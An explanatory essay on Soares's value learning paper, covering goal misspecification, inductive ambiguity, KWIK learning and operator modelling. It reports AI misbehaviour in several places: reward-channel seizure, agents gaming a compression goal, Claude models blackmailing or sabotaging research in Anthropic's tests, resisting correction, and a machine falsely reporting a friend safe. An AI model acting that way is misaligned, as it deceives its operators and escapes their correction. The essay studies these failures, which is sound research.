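# Soares's value learning problem and inductive ambiguity

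## The paper and the learner it imagines

Value learning is the project of building a machine that learns what to value, instead of pursuing a goal that programmers wrote by hand. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make capable machines pursue what people intend. Daniel Dewey suggested the approach in a 2011 paper, according to *Value learning*, a wiki page on LessWrong, the forum where much early discussion of alignment took place. Nate Soares wrote *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The paper examines how a machine could learn values and what might go wrong.

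Soares's opening example is a superintelligent system, a machine far more capable than any human, told to cure cancer. That goal does not rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping test subjects. The operators (the people whose intentions the machine should serve) presumably wanted a cure without any of this. A clever enough machine could work that out, but Soares argues that understanding would not be enough by itself. Humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. Designers would have to build the machine to pursue the operators' intentions as well as understand them.

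MIRI published the paper as technical report 2015–4 on 29 January 2015 and announced it in *New report* as the last of six major reports behind its research agenda. The agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, has a section called "The Value Learning Problem", which corresponds to "Value Specification" in a later edition, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI reported in its *May 2016 Newsletter* that an AAAI Spring Symposium had accepted the paper, but that Soares was taking it instead to a workshop at IJCAI-16, a large AI conference. He spoke there on 9 July 2016, according to the programme in the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. He revised the text for the workshop, and it became a chapter of the collection *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018).

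The wording differs between versions. The 2015 abstract begins with "a superintelligent machine", while the chapter's begins with "autonomous AI systems". Soares first wrote that extracting preferences from a model of a human "is no easy task", and the 2016 text changes "is" to "would be". After the 2015 report was released, Soares also corrected a passage in it and added references in response to readers. Below, "the paper" means the corrected 2015 text.

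### The case against hand-written goals

Soares argues against the common expectation that a simple goal will bring good results if the machine is intelligent enough. One of his targets is a 2007 proposal by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber to instil curiosity and creativity by having an agent seek out new regularities that let it compress its past observations. Soares describes an easier way for the agent to score well. It builds devices that generate cryptographic secrets, has them show it a long series of encrypted observations made from highly regular data, and then has them reveal the key. The agent can then compress what looked like noise all at once, without having discovered anything. Compression goes along with creativity in people, but this goal rewards the agent only for compression.

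The paper's recurring example is based on a proposal in Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested training relatively simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into a far more intelligent machine as its values. Soares treats this as a goal of producing as much recognised happiness as possible and considers how the machine would pursue it. The recogniser responds to outward signs, so anything that displays them adds to the score, whether or not it feels anything. Mechanical figures cost less than people, and small figures cost less than large ones because they use less material. A tonne makes about fourteen figures of 70 kilograms, or a million of one gram. The highest-scoring plan is therefore to make "many, many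 cheap animatronics" that smile at the recogniser.

Soares explains the problem using three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that appear to show positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth. The goal specifies only the number, but it sounds safe because almost all such objects so far have been people, who are roughly two metres tall and morally important.

Soares adds in a footnote that Hibbard has since acknowledged this flaw, but that is not quite right. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that the machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected an objection closely related to the animatronics one, made by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, that such a machine might tile the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard had argued that even a simple neural network can learn to tell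 a smiley face from a human one. It can, but someone has to think of the smiley face before training the network against it, and a powerful search will move on to whatever the trainers did not think of.

Hibbard's proposal is an odd example to use against hand-written goals, since its recogniser is trained and a programmer writes only the instruction to maximise the recogniser's output. If the animatronics argument works, it works against any fixed recogniser that steers a powerful search, so learning from examples does not automatically escape it.

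The general form of the argument comes from *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose a system optimises a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them. It will often push the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives a small example with n = 2 and k = 1. Let x be happiness, y be beauty, and x + y be the true value of a world. Limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20, and neither variable can be negative. The best possible world has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64.

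Suppose a machine starts at x = 3 and y = 3, a total of 6, and maximises x alone. Its goal contains nothing against beauty, but beauty uses up resources that could raise x, so the machine cuts y to zero. That frees enough to raise x to about 4.25, and the total drops from 6 to about 4.25.

Russell's word "often" matters because neglecting a variable does not always make the world worse. If the same machine starts at x = 2 and y = 2, a total of 4, it makes the world slightly better. Neth also describes a case in which the neglected variable falls to its minimum without harm, because putting everything into the other variable was the best use of resources anyway. He proposes that full optimisation must leave the world worse than it started if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every attainable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The moral worth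 of the beings in the world plausibly meets this condition, which is enough for the animatronics example. The result covers only the end point of optimisation, not how soon things turn bad.

An Alignment Forum post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, raises a different doubt about Russell's claim. The claim is likely true when a system drives the variables in its objective to unusual values, but less obviously true when ordinary, plausible values are enough. Soares leaves room for systems of the second kind in a footnote, where he calls "limited optimization" a promising line of research and sets it aside.

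Soares had supported Russell's point with an analogy to linear programming, the mathematics of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. He first wrote that the maximum "tends to occur on a vertex", meaning a corner of the permitted region, and that the best solution to a goal similarly tends to lie on an edge of the space of possibilities. In the LessWrong thread under Soares's announcement, also titled *The Value Learning Problem*, an early reader objected that he had used "tends to" for both a theorem about linear programming and a guess about goals. The reader thought the whole paper had this fault, because its claims ranged from uncontroversial theorems to things that were probably false as stated, and its language didn't distinguish between them.

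Soares reworded the passage, which now uses "it is a theorem" for the claim about linear programming and "for intuitively similar reasons" for the claim about goals in general. He added that he had no time to check the rest closely. The new wording makes clear that the claim about goals rests on an analogy, but it doesn't strengthen that analogy. In Neth's example, the complete goal has its best point midway along a curved boundary, and only the goal that leaves out beauty has its best point at a corner.

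People who anticipate the animatronics usually want to patch the goal. If the goal requires that the emotions belong to actual humans, the machine may drug them. If drugs are forbidden, it may manipulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly. Soares argues that each rule blocks one way to reach a high count, but the machine is still maximising the count, so it moves to the nearest way that remains. A designer would have to foresee all of them, and even then the machine would still be searching for outcomes that people regard as bad. Soares thinks it imprudent to build a machine whose safety depends on that search failing.

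Soares supports the claim that searches find routes nobody imagined with a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which a genetic algorithm had to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced a standalone oscillator if it had run on an abstract model of the circuit board that included only the features humans thought relevant. On real hardware, it used the printed circuit tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. This is one anecdote about a weak search, and it shows only that a search can find an unforeseen route. But a designer who cannot list the relevant features of a circuit board is unlikely to be able to list those of human life.

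The section that makes this case is titled "Valuable Goals Cannot Be Directly Specified", but it ends with the more careful claim that, "assuming that value is fragile", specifying value by hand is difficult if not impossible. The assumption is Yudkowsky's thesis that human values do not all follow from some simple seed, and that failure along a single dimension, such as too little respect for freedom, could destroy nearly everything worth having. Soares does not argue for it. Another reader in the LessWrong thread was surprised to find the conclusion taken as given, and suggested life expectancy, adjusted for quality of life, as a rough starting goal. Someone replied that life expectancy is higher in better societies because good things currently go together. A machine that maximised it directly could find many ways to make lives longer and worse, and a quality adjustment strong enough to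 prevent this would have to include everything that makes a life good. This argument rules out life expectancy as something to maximise, but it does not prove that value is fragile.

Language models have since changed the dispute. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad almost as well as an ordinary person, and in text that anyone can read. He argued that MIRI had expected difficulty both in specifying a function that matches human judgement and in getting a machine to care about that function, and that GPT-4 was evidence that the specifying is easier than MIRI had suggested. He accepts that nobody should write values by hand, but thinks the complexity of value shows little beyond that. Soares, whom Barnett quotes, remembers the older argument differently. In his account,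 a machine would of course figure out what people value, and "the hard bit is in making it care".

The 2015 paper partly supports each of them. Its contraceptives example illustrates exactly the distinction Soares draws, but its pages on Schmidhuber and Hibbard are about specification. The remaining dispute is over whether an average human's judgement is a good enough target for a powerful search. Barnett considers a stricter standard unreasonable, while Soares's argument about patches suggests that such a search would end up precisely in the target's small gaps.

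### How the learner works

Nobody can write down a rule for recognising cats in video, so engineers build systems that learn the rule from examples. Soares proposes the same approach for goals, which nobody can write down either. In inductive value learning, a machine generalises from outcomes that people have labelled as good or bad.

Soares imagines a machine that takes in large amounts of sense data and uses them to build a world model, an internal account of what exists and what causes what. It uses the model to predict the outcomes of each available action, where an outcome is a possible state or history of the world as the model describes it. The machine has some method of rating outcomes, and it takes the action that leads to the best one. With only these parts, it would be a planner with a fixed goal. It becomes a value learner because certain observations, or certain updates to the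 world model, supply labels that change the ratings.

Soares gives no formula, but the arrangement can be written as one. The machine takes the action a that maximizes the sum of P(o | a) × R(o) over all outcomes o, where P(o | a) is the probability that the world model assigns to o if the machine takes a, and R(o) is the rating of o given all labels received so far. Soares does not mention weighting by probability at this point, but one of his later examples, in which very small probabilities come to dominate the machine's actions, depends on it.

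Here is the cancer case again, with invented numbers. One plan finds a cure quickly by kidnapping test subjects, and its outcome is rated 10. Another uses volunteers, takes longer, and is rated 8. If both plans are sure to work, the machine chooses the first. Then the operators label some outcomes that involve kidnapping as very bad, the first plan's rating falls to −100, and the machine chooses the second. Its predictions are the same, but its ranking of the plans has changed. The whole scheme depends on the machine extending the labels from the outcomes the operators judged to one they never saw.

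Soares calls the sketch a simplification and leaves basic questions open, including what exactly an outcome is and what format the training data would take. The engineer and the cat recogniser both work with the same images, but an outcome is an item in the machine's own world model, and the labels have to attach to it there. He also says little about earlier technical work. When a reader of the LessWrong thread asked whether the paper covered the existing literature on preference learning, Soares answered "Not really", since he knew of little work on highly advanced systems learning the whole of human values. Another reader thought a critique of that literature would have shown where to start.

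In a footnote, Soares rejects a simpler design based on reinforcement learning, in which a machine receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that increase it. The operators could then direct the machine by controlling the reward. But the reward reaches the machine as an observation, and anything that produces the right observations satisfies a goal about observations. An intelligent enough machine would behave as intended only until it could take decisive control of the reward channel. According to *Value learning*, Dewey had already objected in 2011 that maximising reward can diverge from maximising value.

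Rating outcomes avoids this failure. If the machine seizes a sensor while the patients die, its world model describes a world in which the patients die, and the machine rates that world. However, the protection is only as good as the ratings, and the labels that shape them still arrive through an observation channel that the machine might be able to influence.

The rest of Soares's paper deals with problems that arise from this design. The labelled examples may fit several rules that give different answers in new cases, and the machine would have to notice the differences that matter and ask about them, which is called ambiguity identification. To tell which questions matter, it may need an operator model, the part of its world model that describes the operator and what the operator wants. If the machine comes to describe the world in new terms, it must work out which parts of the new description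 correspond to the things the labels referred to, which is called ontology identification. And because the machine chooses by its present ratings, it may act to stop anyone from changing them unless its designers can make it corrigible, meaning that it doesn't resist, deceive or manipulate operators who try to correct it or shut it down.

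## Examples that fit more than one goal

If the operators label real cases of happy people as good and real cases of pointless suffering as bad, the labels fit both the rule that human happiness is good and the rule that anything human-shaped that proclaims happiness is good. Soares thinks the second rule may be the simplest one that fits. A smiling animatronic labelled as bad would rule out the second rule, but he finds it entirely plausible that nobody would include one, because the point seems too obvious.

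This condition is called an inductive ambiguity, and dealing with it is called ambiguity identification. The 2015 text introduces the subject under the heading "Unforeseen Inductions" and uses "ambiguity identification" only near the end of that section. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, also circulated as *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, lists "Ambiguity Identification" as a technical problem. It suggests research into queries that resemble earlier examples but differ along the neglected dimension.

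Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues use the longer name, "inductive ambiguity identification", in a second MIRI agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They credit the name to Soares and Fallenstein, whose heading lacks the word "inductive", and cite Soares's paper for the problem itself. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the institute planned to spend about half its time on the new agenda.

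### The tanks and the coin

Soares illustrates the condition with what he calls a classic parable. Researchers photographed empty woods on one day and woods with concealed tanks on the next, and trained a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to tell the two sets apart. It did extremely well, even on pictures the researchers had withheld from training, but poorly on new ones. The first day had been sunny and the second cloudy, and the classifier had learned to measure brightness. The researchers could not detect the mistake with the withheld pictures because those came from the same two days.

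The versions of this story conflict. Soares cites a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but in that article the tanks appeared on the sunny day. Taylor and colleagues cite the same article for a different story, in which the US Army wanted to distinguish American tanks from Soviet ones. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reprints the Dreyfus passage along with many other versions. These versions differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs, and whether the cue was cloud, shadow, time of day or how the film was developed. None leads back to a first-hand report of the failure.

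The essay concludes that the incident probably never happened. The story probably started with a comment that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered making at a meeting in Los Angeles around the early 1960s. After a talk about a network that detected tanks, he suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. The essay tentatively matches the talk to work by Kanal and Randall, whose 1964 paper mentions no such failure. They also reduced their pictures to black and white in a way that may have removed any differences in overall brightness.

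A footnote by Taylor and colleagues gives a better-sourced example. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them that his laboratory had once prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier sorted the bugs very accurately by using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) documents a case involving a goal. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still dodging competently. The reward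 was correct, but reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, and the agent had learned to go right.

Another of their experiments is an even clearer case of ambiguity. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the trainers meant the shape rather than the colour, and the training was consistent with both.

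In CoinRun, placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. In both cases, though, the experimenters already knew to vary the coin's position, while Soares was worried about dimensions that nobody thinks of.

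The test score can also be hard to interpret without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained with the coin at the right got it in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Better dodging of monsters and lava could account for the difference. The same work describes a second agent, designed to extrapolate concepts, which kept learning on the test levels without reward information. It turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

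### Counting the rules that fit

Let X be the set of possible cases, and let H be the hypothesis class, the set of rules the learner can consider. Each rule answers yes or no for every case in X. A new case x is ambiguous if two rules in H, h and h′, both match all the labels received so far but disagree on x, so that h(x) ≠ h′(x). Ambiguity therefore depends on the hypothesis class as well as on the labels.

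With n yes-or-no features, there are 2^n possible cases. A rule assigns one of two labels to each case, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules. After m distinct cases are labelled, 2^(2^n − m) rules still fit. For example, with ten features and 100 labelled cases, 924 of the 1,024 cases are unlabelled, and 2^924 rules (a 279-digit number) fit the labels.

A learner that admits all of these rules can't generalise. If a rule fits the labels, reversing its answer on one unseen case produces another rule that fits them equally well. For every unseen case, the surviving rules can therefore be paired so that one rule in each pair gives yes and the other gives no. The learner has to ask about all 924 cases, because the answer to one gives it no information about the others.

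Some restriction on the possible goals has to come from outside the data. If the learner considers only the ten rules of the form "yes exactly when feature i is present", it needs at most nine questions to identify one, even with no labelled examples to start from. But this restriction rules out every goal that depends on two features at once.

### Answering only when the rules agree

Taylor and colleagues considered several starting points for the problem, including a learning theory framework called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". Li, Littman and Walsh defined it in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). For each case, the learner either gives an answer or outputs a symbol meaning "I don't know", after which it observes the label. The probability that any answer in the whole run is off by more than a tolerance ε must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know"s must stay below a fixed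 bound. This guarantee, which the tank classifier lacked, holds even if an adversary chooses the cases, so new cases don't have to resemble old ones.

When the hypothesis class is finite and the labels contain no errors, a simple algorithm is enough. The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels. If all the rules agree about a new case, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it asks for the correct label and discards the rules that got the case wrong. Each question removes at least one rule, so a class of |H| rules needs at most |H| − 1 questions.

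In Soares's version of the tank story, the two original labels are "yes" for a tank under an overcast sky and "no" for empty woods in sunshine. With two features there are 16 possible rules, and four of them fit:

| Say yes when there is... | Tank, sunny | No tank, overcast |
|---|---|---|
| a tank | yes | no |
| an overcast sky | no | yes |
| a tank and an overcast sky | no | no |
| a tank or an overcast sky | yes | yes |

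The rules give different answers for a tank in sunshine, so the learner requests a label. The label "yes" eliminates the second and third rules. The remaining two give different answers for empty woods under cloud, so the learner requests another label, and "no" leaves only the intended rule.

This is less efficient than it looks, because the operators have now labelled all four kinds of picture. A real saving needs a smaller class of rules. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that only memorises answers may need an answer for each. If the form of the rule is known in advance, there are only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the algorithm needs at most 89 questions.

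A learner that guesses can go wrong when its own choices determine what it sees. Suppose a program has to find the lowest-cost of three routes and observes only the costs of the edges it travels. It begins with the middle route, which costs 13, and fits plausible weights to what it observed. By those weights the top route would cost 14. It actually costs 12, but the program never tries it and so never finds out. A KWIK learner detects that its observations don't determine the cost of one edge on the top route, so it tries that route. A value learner could get stuck with a wrong goal in much the same way, but it would have to ask rather than experiment, because experimenting might bring about a terrible outcome.

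A learner that refuses to guess can need a very large number of questions. For example, a rule might give a positive answer only if several features are all present. With n features, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. For 40 features, that is 41 mistakes against roughly a million questions. This is awkward for value learning because, on Yudkowsky's fragility thesis, a good outcome is roughly one in which many conditions all hold. Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of rules or linear rules in few dimensions.

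### When the right rule is missing

KWIK's guarantee of accuracy also depends on realizability, the assumption that the hypothesis class contains a correct rule. Suppose the rules can refer to faces, voices and posture but not to brains. A happy person and a good enough animatronic then have the same description, so every rule that fits the person's label gives the animatronic the same label. The learner therefore doesn't request a label for the animatronic, and the case isn't ambiguous under the formal definition above.

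The algorithm can sometimes detect that its class is faulty, because a label may contradict every remaining rule. But in this framework the learner sees a label only after asking for one, and here it never asks. Adding brains, or everything else in the world model, to the list of features would help, but each extra feature doubles the number of cases and squares the number of possible rules. The learner therefore risks being confidently wrong if its class is too narrow, and may never stop asking for labels if the class is too broad. This seems to be the central difficulty with using KWIK for Soares's problem, and nobody has yet found a class that is clearly both broad enough and small enough for human values.

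Taylor and colleagues wanted a procedure that would detect when the world contains patterns that none of its rules can model, and flag its predictions accordingly. A version of KWIK by Szita and Szepesvári handles some failures of realizability, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules. Taylor and colleagues also suggested replacing explicit rules with one probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. Useful guarantees might then require only that the mixture include a good distribution, but exact calculation would be intractable.

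The other surveyed methods have related weaknesses. A Bayesian classifier keeps probabilities over its possible settings. It will assign appropriately uncertain probabilities to a tank in sunshine, but only if someone has included a setting that represents how much light levels matter. An active learner chooses which cases the operators should label, and can pick ones that split the remaining rules in half. With the ten single-feature rules, it needs four questions instead of nine. Its guarantees usually assume either a very simple hypothesis class or that new cases come from a distribution that was available in training. The second assumption can fail, because an army that hears about the classifier may start disguising its tanks.

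Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that contains the right one about, say, 95% of the time. A set with more than one label warns that the example may be ambiguous. The method assumes, roughly, that the order of the examples carries no information. Its 5% error rate is also not reassuring if a single error could be a disaster.

In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2026) studies a learner that may answer with several labels at once. An answer counts as correct if at least one of its labels is right and the true rule permits all of them. Kosoy proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds stays bounded, grows like √N, or grows like N, depending on the hypothesis class. This makes precise when hedged answers can be learned, but it still assumes that the class contains a true rule.

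### What else could they have meant?

Yudkowsky doubts that this kind of questioning is quite the right model, because finding exactly where a boundary lies is different from noticing that the operators may have had another boundary in mind. Brightness is a very simple concept, so a learner given the tank photographs would probably pick it up first. It might then show the operators random fields of pixels at intermediate light levels. The operators, with no idea what was going on, would label them "not tanks", and the learner would learn a more exact brightness threshold. A person looking at the same photographs would see several concepts they might be meant to illustrate, and would ask which was intended.

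The objection applies to the formal definition too. Two rules whose brightness thresholds differ by 1% disagree about some picture, and the definition treats this the same as a disagreement between a tank rule and a weather rule. A KWIK learner with a tank rule in its hypothesis class would not answer wrongly on a picture of a tank in sunshine, but it could ask the operators a tiresome number of questions about slight differences in brightness. It has no measure of which rules represent different ideas that a person might plausibly have meant.

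In the LessWrong thread about Soares's paper, Kaj Sotala, a researcher who had written a paper on concept learning, said that ambiguity identification was a classic question in psychological research on how humans learn concepts. He pointed to the work of the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and his colleagues. They ask why a child who sees three kinds of horse takes the word "horse" to cover all horses, even though the examples fit "all horses except Clydesdales" and "all animals" just as well.

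Their answer combines two considerations. First, if "horse" meant any animal, it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three examples were horses. If one animal in a hundred is a horse, three animals picked at random would all be horses only one time in a million. This counts heavily against "all animals" but not against "all horses except Clydesdales". Second, the child has a prior expectation that common words pick out coherent categories, which counts against "all horses except Clydesdales", so only "all horses" does well on both considerations.

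Soares accepted the point and added references to Sotala and Tenenbaum. His text also leaves open the possibility that a simpler criterion might work. *My new paper* summarises Sotala's argument that the human brain seems to form concepts using a fairly limited set of rules and mechanisms. If so, a machine that used similar ones might learn similar concepts. He allows for complications, including the roles of the human body and social life.

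Tenenbaum's account gives a principled way to judge which rules are plausible, which is what Yudkowsky found missing. It selects the most plausible rule, but a value learner also needs to know when the second most plausible is close enough that it should ask which one is intended. The coincidence argument can also mislead. If the concept were simply "tank", it would be suspicious that every tank photograph showed an overcast sky, so the argument favours "tank and overcast". A person discounts this coincidence because they can guess that the photographer took all the tank pictures on one afternoon. To do the same, the machine would need to model how its examples were produced as well as what they contain.

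### Training on cases like the test

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human text and can represent most distinctions that people care about. Its training examples may still leave open which of those distinctions should govern its behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the AI company Anthropic, though it doesn't call it inductive ambiguity. The researchers tested the company's Claude models in fictional scenarios with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. Older models sometimes chose the unethical way.

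To fix this, the team first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also gave ethical reasons for its choice reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of that data reduced it to about 1%.

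Separate automated audits showed no such improvement. The transcripts fit both a broad rule about behaving ethically and a narrow one about this kind of scene. A test made of similar scenes could not show which rule the model had learned, just as the withheld photographs could not in the tank example. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that received this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

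Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. People running audits noticed the gap and had to work out for themselves what the missing examples should be. The best examples they found were conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, which looked quite unlike the test. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the model misbehaved 19% of the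 time on the tests.

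## Choosing what to ask by modelling what people want

A learner that can detect ambiguities still has to decide which one to ask about first. Soares imagines a machine that spends its first week asking the operators about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that having a brain matters more than elevation. But if every happy person in the examples had a brain and lived near sea level, the machine can't learn from the labels whether either matters. A KWIK learner would eventually ask about both, but its guarantee limits only the number of questions, not their order.

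Soares proposes that the machine study its operators as well as the labels. A machine with a good enough model of humans may already have the data to work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. Designers would designate one part of the machine's world model as the operator model, write explicit rules for extracting the operator's preferences from it, and adjust the ratings of outcomes to match. Soares calls this a "do what I mean" architecture. It is attractive because programmers would no longer have to assemble exactly the right training set.

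If the machine uses the operator model only to decide what to ask, a mistake in the model wastes the operators' time or delays an important question, but if the machine also uses it to set the ratings directly, the same mistake becomes part of the goal. Soares moves from the first use to the second, more ambitious one without comparing them.

### A robot that names its doubts

Roboticists have built something close to the modest version. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) parallels Soares's work but does not cite it. In its example, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee by guiding it across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or had too much to attend to.

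In their model, each path τ has measurable features φᵢ(τ), such as the tilt of the cup or the distance to the laptop. The person's reward is the sum of θᵢφᵢ(τ), where θᵢ is how much feature i matters to them. The person chooses a path with probability proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)), where βᵢ is how much attention they give feature i. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour, so an indifferent person (θᵢ = 0) and an inattentive one (βᵢ = 0) produce the same demonstrations.

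The robot deals with this in several steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.2, judges whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task, and the robot drops the rest.
2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either pursued the feature or ignored it, and infers which set of features the person most likely neglected.
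4. It names those features, for instance by saying that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations with them in mind.
5. It learns the reward from both sets, relying on the old demonstrations for the features the person attended to at first and on the new ones for the features it named.

The researchers first tested this on a simulated arm with four relevant features: distance to the laptop, distance to a human, height above the table and uprightness of the cup. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, followed by up to five targeted ones. The score was the true reward of the 20 test paths that the robot's learned reward ranked highest. When the person had neglected one feature, the method beat requests about randomly chosen features in all four cases and came close to a version that was told the right answer.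 With two neglected features it still did better than random requests, by varying amounts. It also worked when the researchers added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions. The test favoured the method because the simulated people followed the same equation that the robot assumed.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed them the path it would currently take, or named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale where 1 is the full range of reward across the test paths, reward changed by +0.021 when the robot named the feature, −0.018 without guidance and −0.016 when it showed its path. The differences are statistically significant but small.

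They also depend on the last step of the method, which weights the new demonstrations according to what the robot asked people to attend to. The robot made such a request only in the explanation condition, so the weighting was used only there. Without it, the explanation condition scored −0.017, about as badly as the others. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by giving the robot good grounds to assume what people were trying to show it. People who only watched the robot often misidentified the neglected feature.

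The study is also limited because the explanation always named the right feature. It tested how people respond to a good question but not whether the robot could find one, which the simulations tested.

More seriously for Soares's problem, people supplied the list of candidate features in advance. The robot can ask about the laptop because someone included distance to the laptop among its measurements. The language model can only shorten the list, and its instructions are to reject a feature when the relevance is unclear, so the robot would drop the kind of doubtful feature that Soares wanted a machine to ask about. The method also looks for features that vary too much, but in Soares's example every happy person has a brain, and the robot would tend to treat the lack of variation as a sign that the teacher had handled the feature with care.

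### Asking for a choice instead of a lesson

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot show people two paths and ask which is better, instead of asking them to demonstrate again what they had already struggled with. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and starts afresh on the neglected ones. It then picks the pair of paths from which it should learn most about the weights, usually one that differs on a neglected feature.

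In simulation, this beat a standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across all 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen scene with two neglected features. In a second study with 12 people, both the new starting point and an explanation naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. The researchers again gave the system the correct list of neglected features.

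In simulation, when only one feature was neglected, the explanations helped for the first few questions and then made the results worse. A person who judges two paths only by their distance from the laptop doesn't show how they would trade that distance against spilled coffee. One participant had the same difficulty and wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

Choosing the most informative question can also lead a machine to ask about irrelevant details, such as the wind. Suppose the machine is completely unsure whether the operators like a breeze, and 90% sure that they care only whether human-shaped things look happy, not whether those things have brains. An answer about the breeze would give it one bit of information, and an answer about brains only about 0.47 bits. But none of the machine's plans affects the wind. It can help real people, for a value of 6,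 or build animatronics, for a value of 10 if brains don't matter and −20 if they do. Without asking, it builds the animatronics, with an expected value of 7. Asking about brains first raises the expected value to 9.6, so that question is worth 2.6, while the question about the breeze is worth nothing.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this rule to assistants built on language models. The assistant generates several guesses about what the user might want, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. On a household planning test in which language models played the users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

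The rule would put Soares's questions in a sensible order, provided the machine already assigns some probability to brains mattering. If that probability is one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the question is worth only 0.026, and a small penalty for asking is enough to keep the machine from ever asking it. The quality of the questions therefore depends on the operator model, which the machine must first acquire.

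### What behaviour leaves open

People's behaviour is an obvious source of evidence about what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised in 2000, uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward it is pursuing. Soares counts it as a "do what I mean" approach but objects that existing versions do not capture the full problem, because observations alone may not express what people want.

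His example is an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The machine can either take the friend to safety or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it. The betrayal is better if judged by what the operator sees, since the reports are identical and life is more comfortable, but hardly anyone who knew the facts would prefer it.

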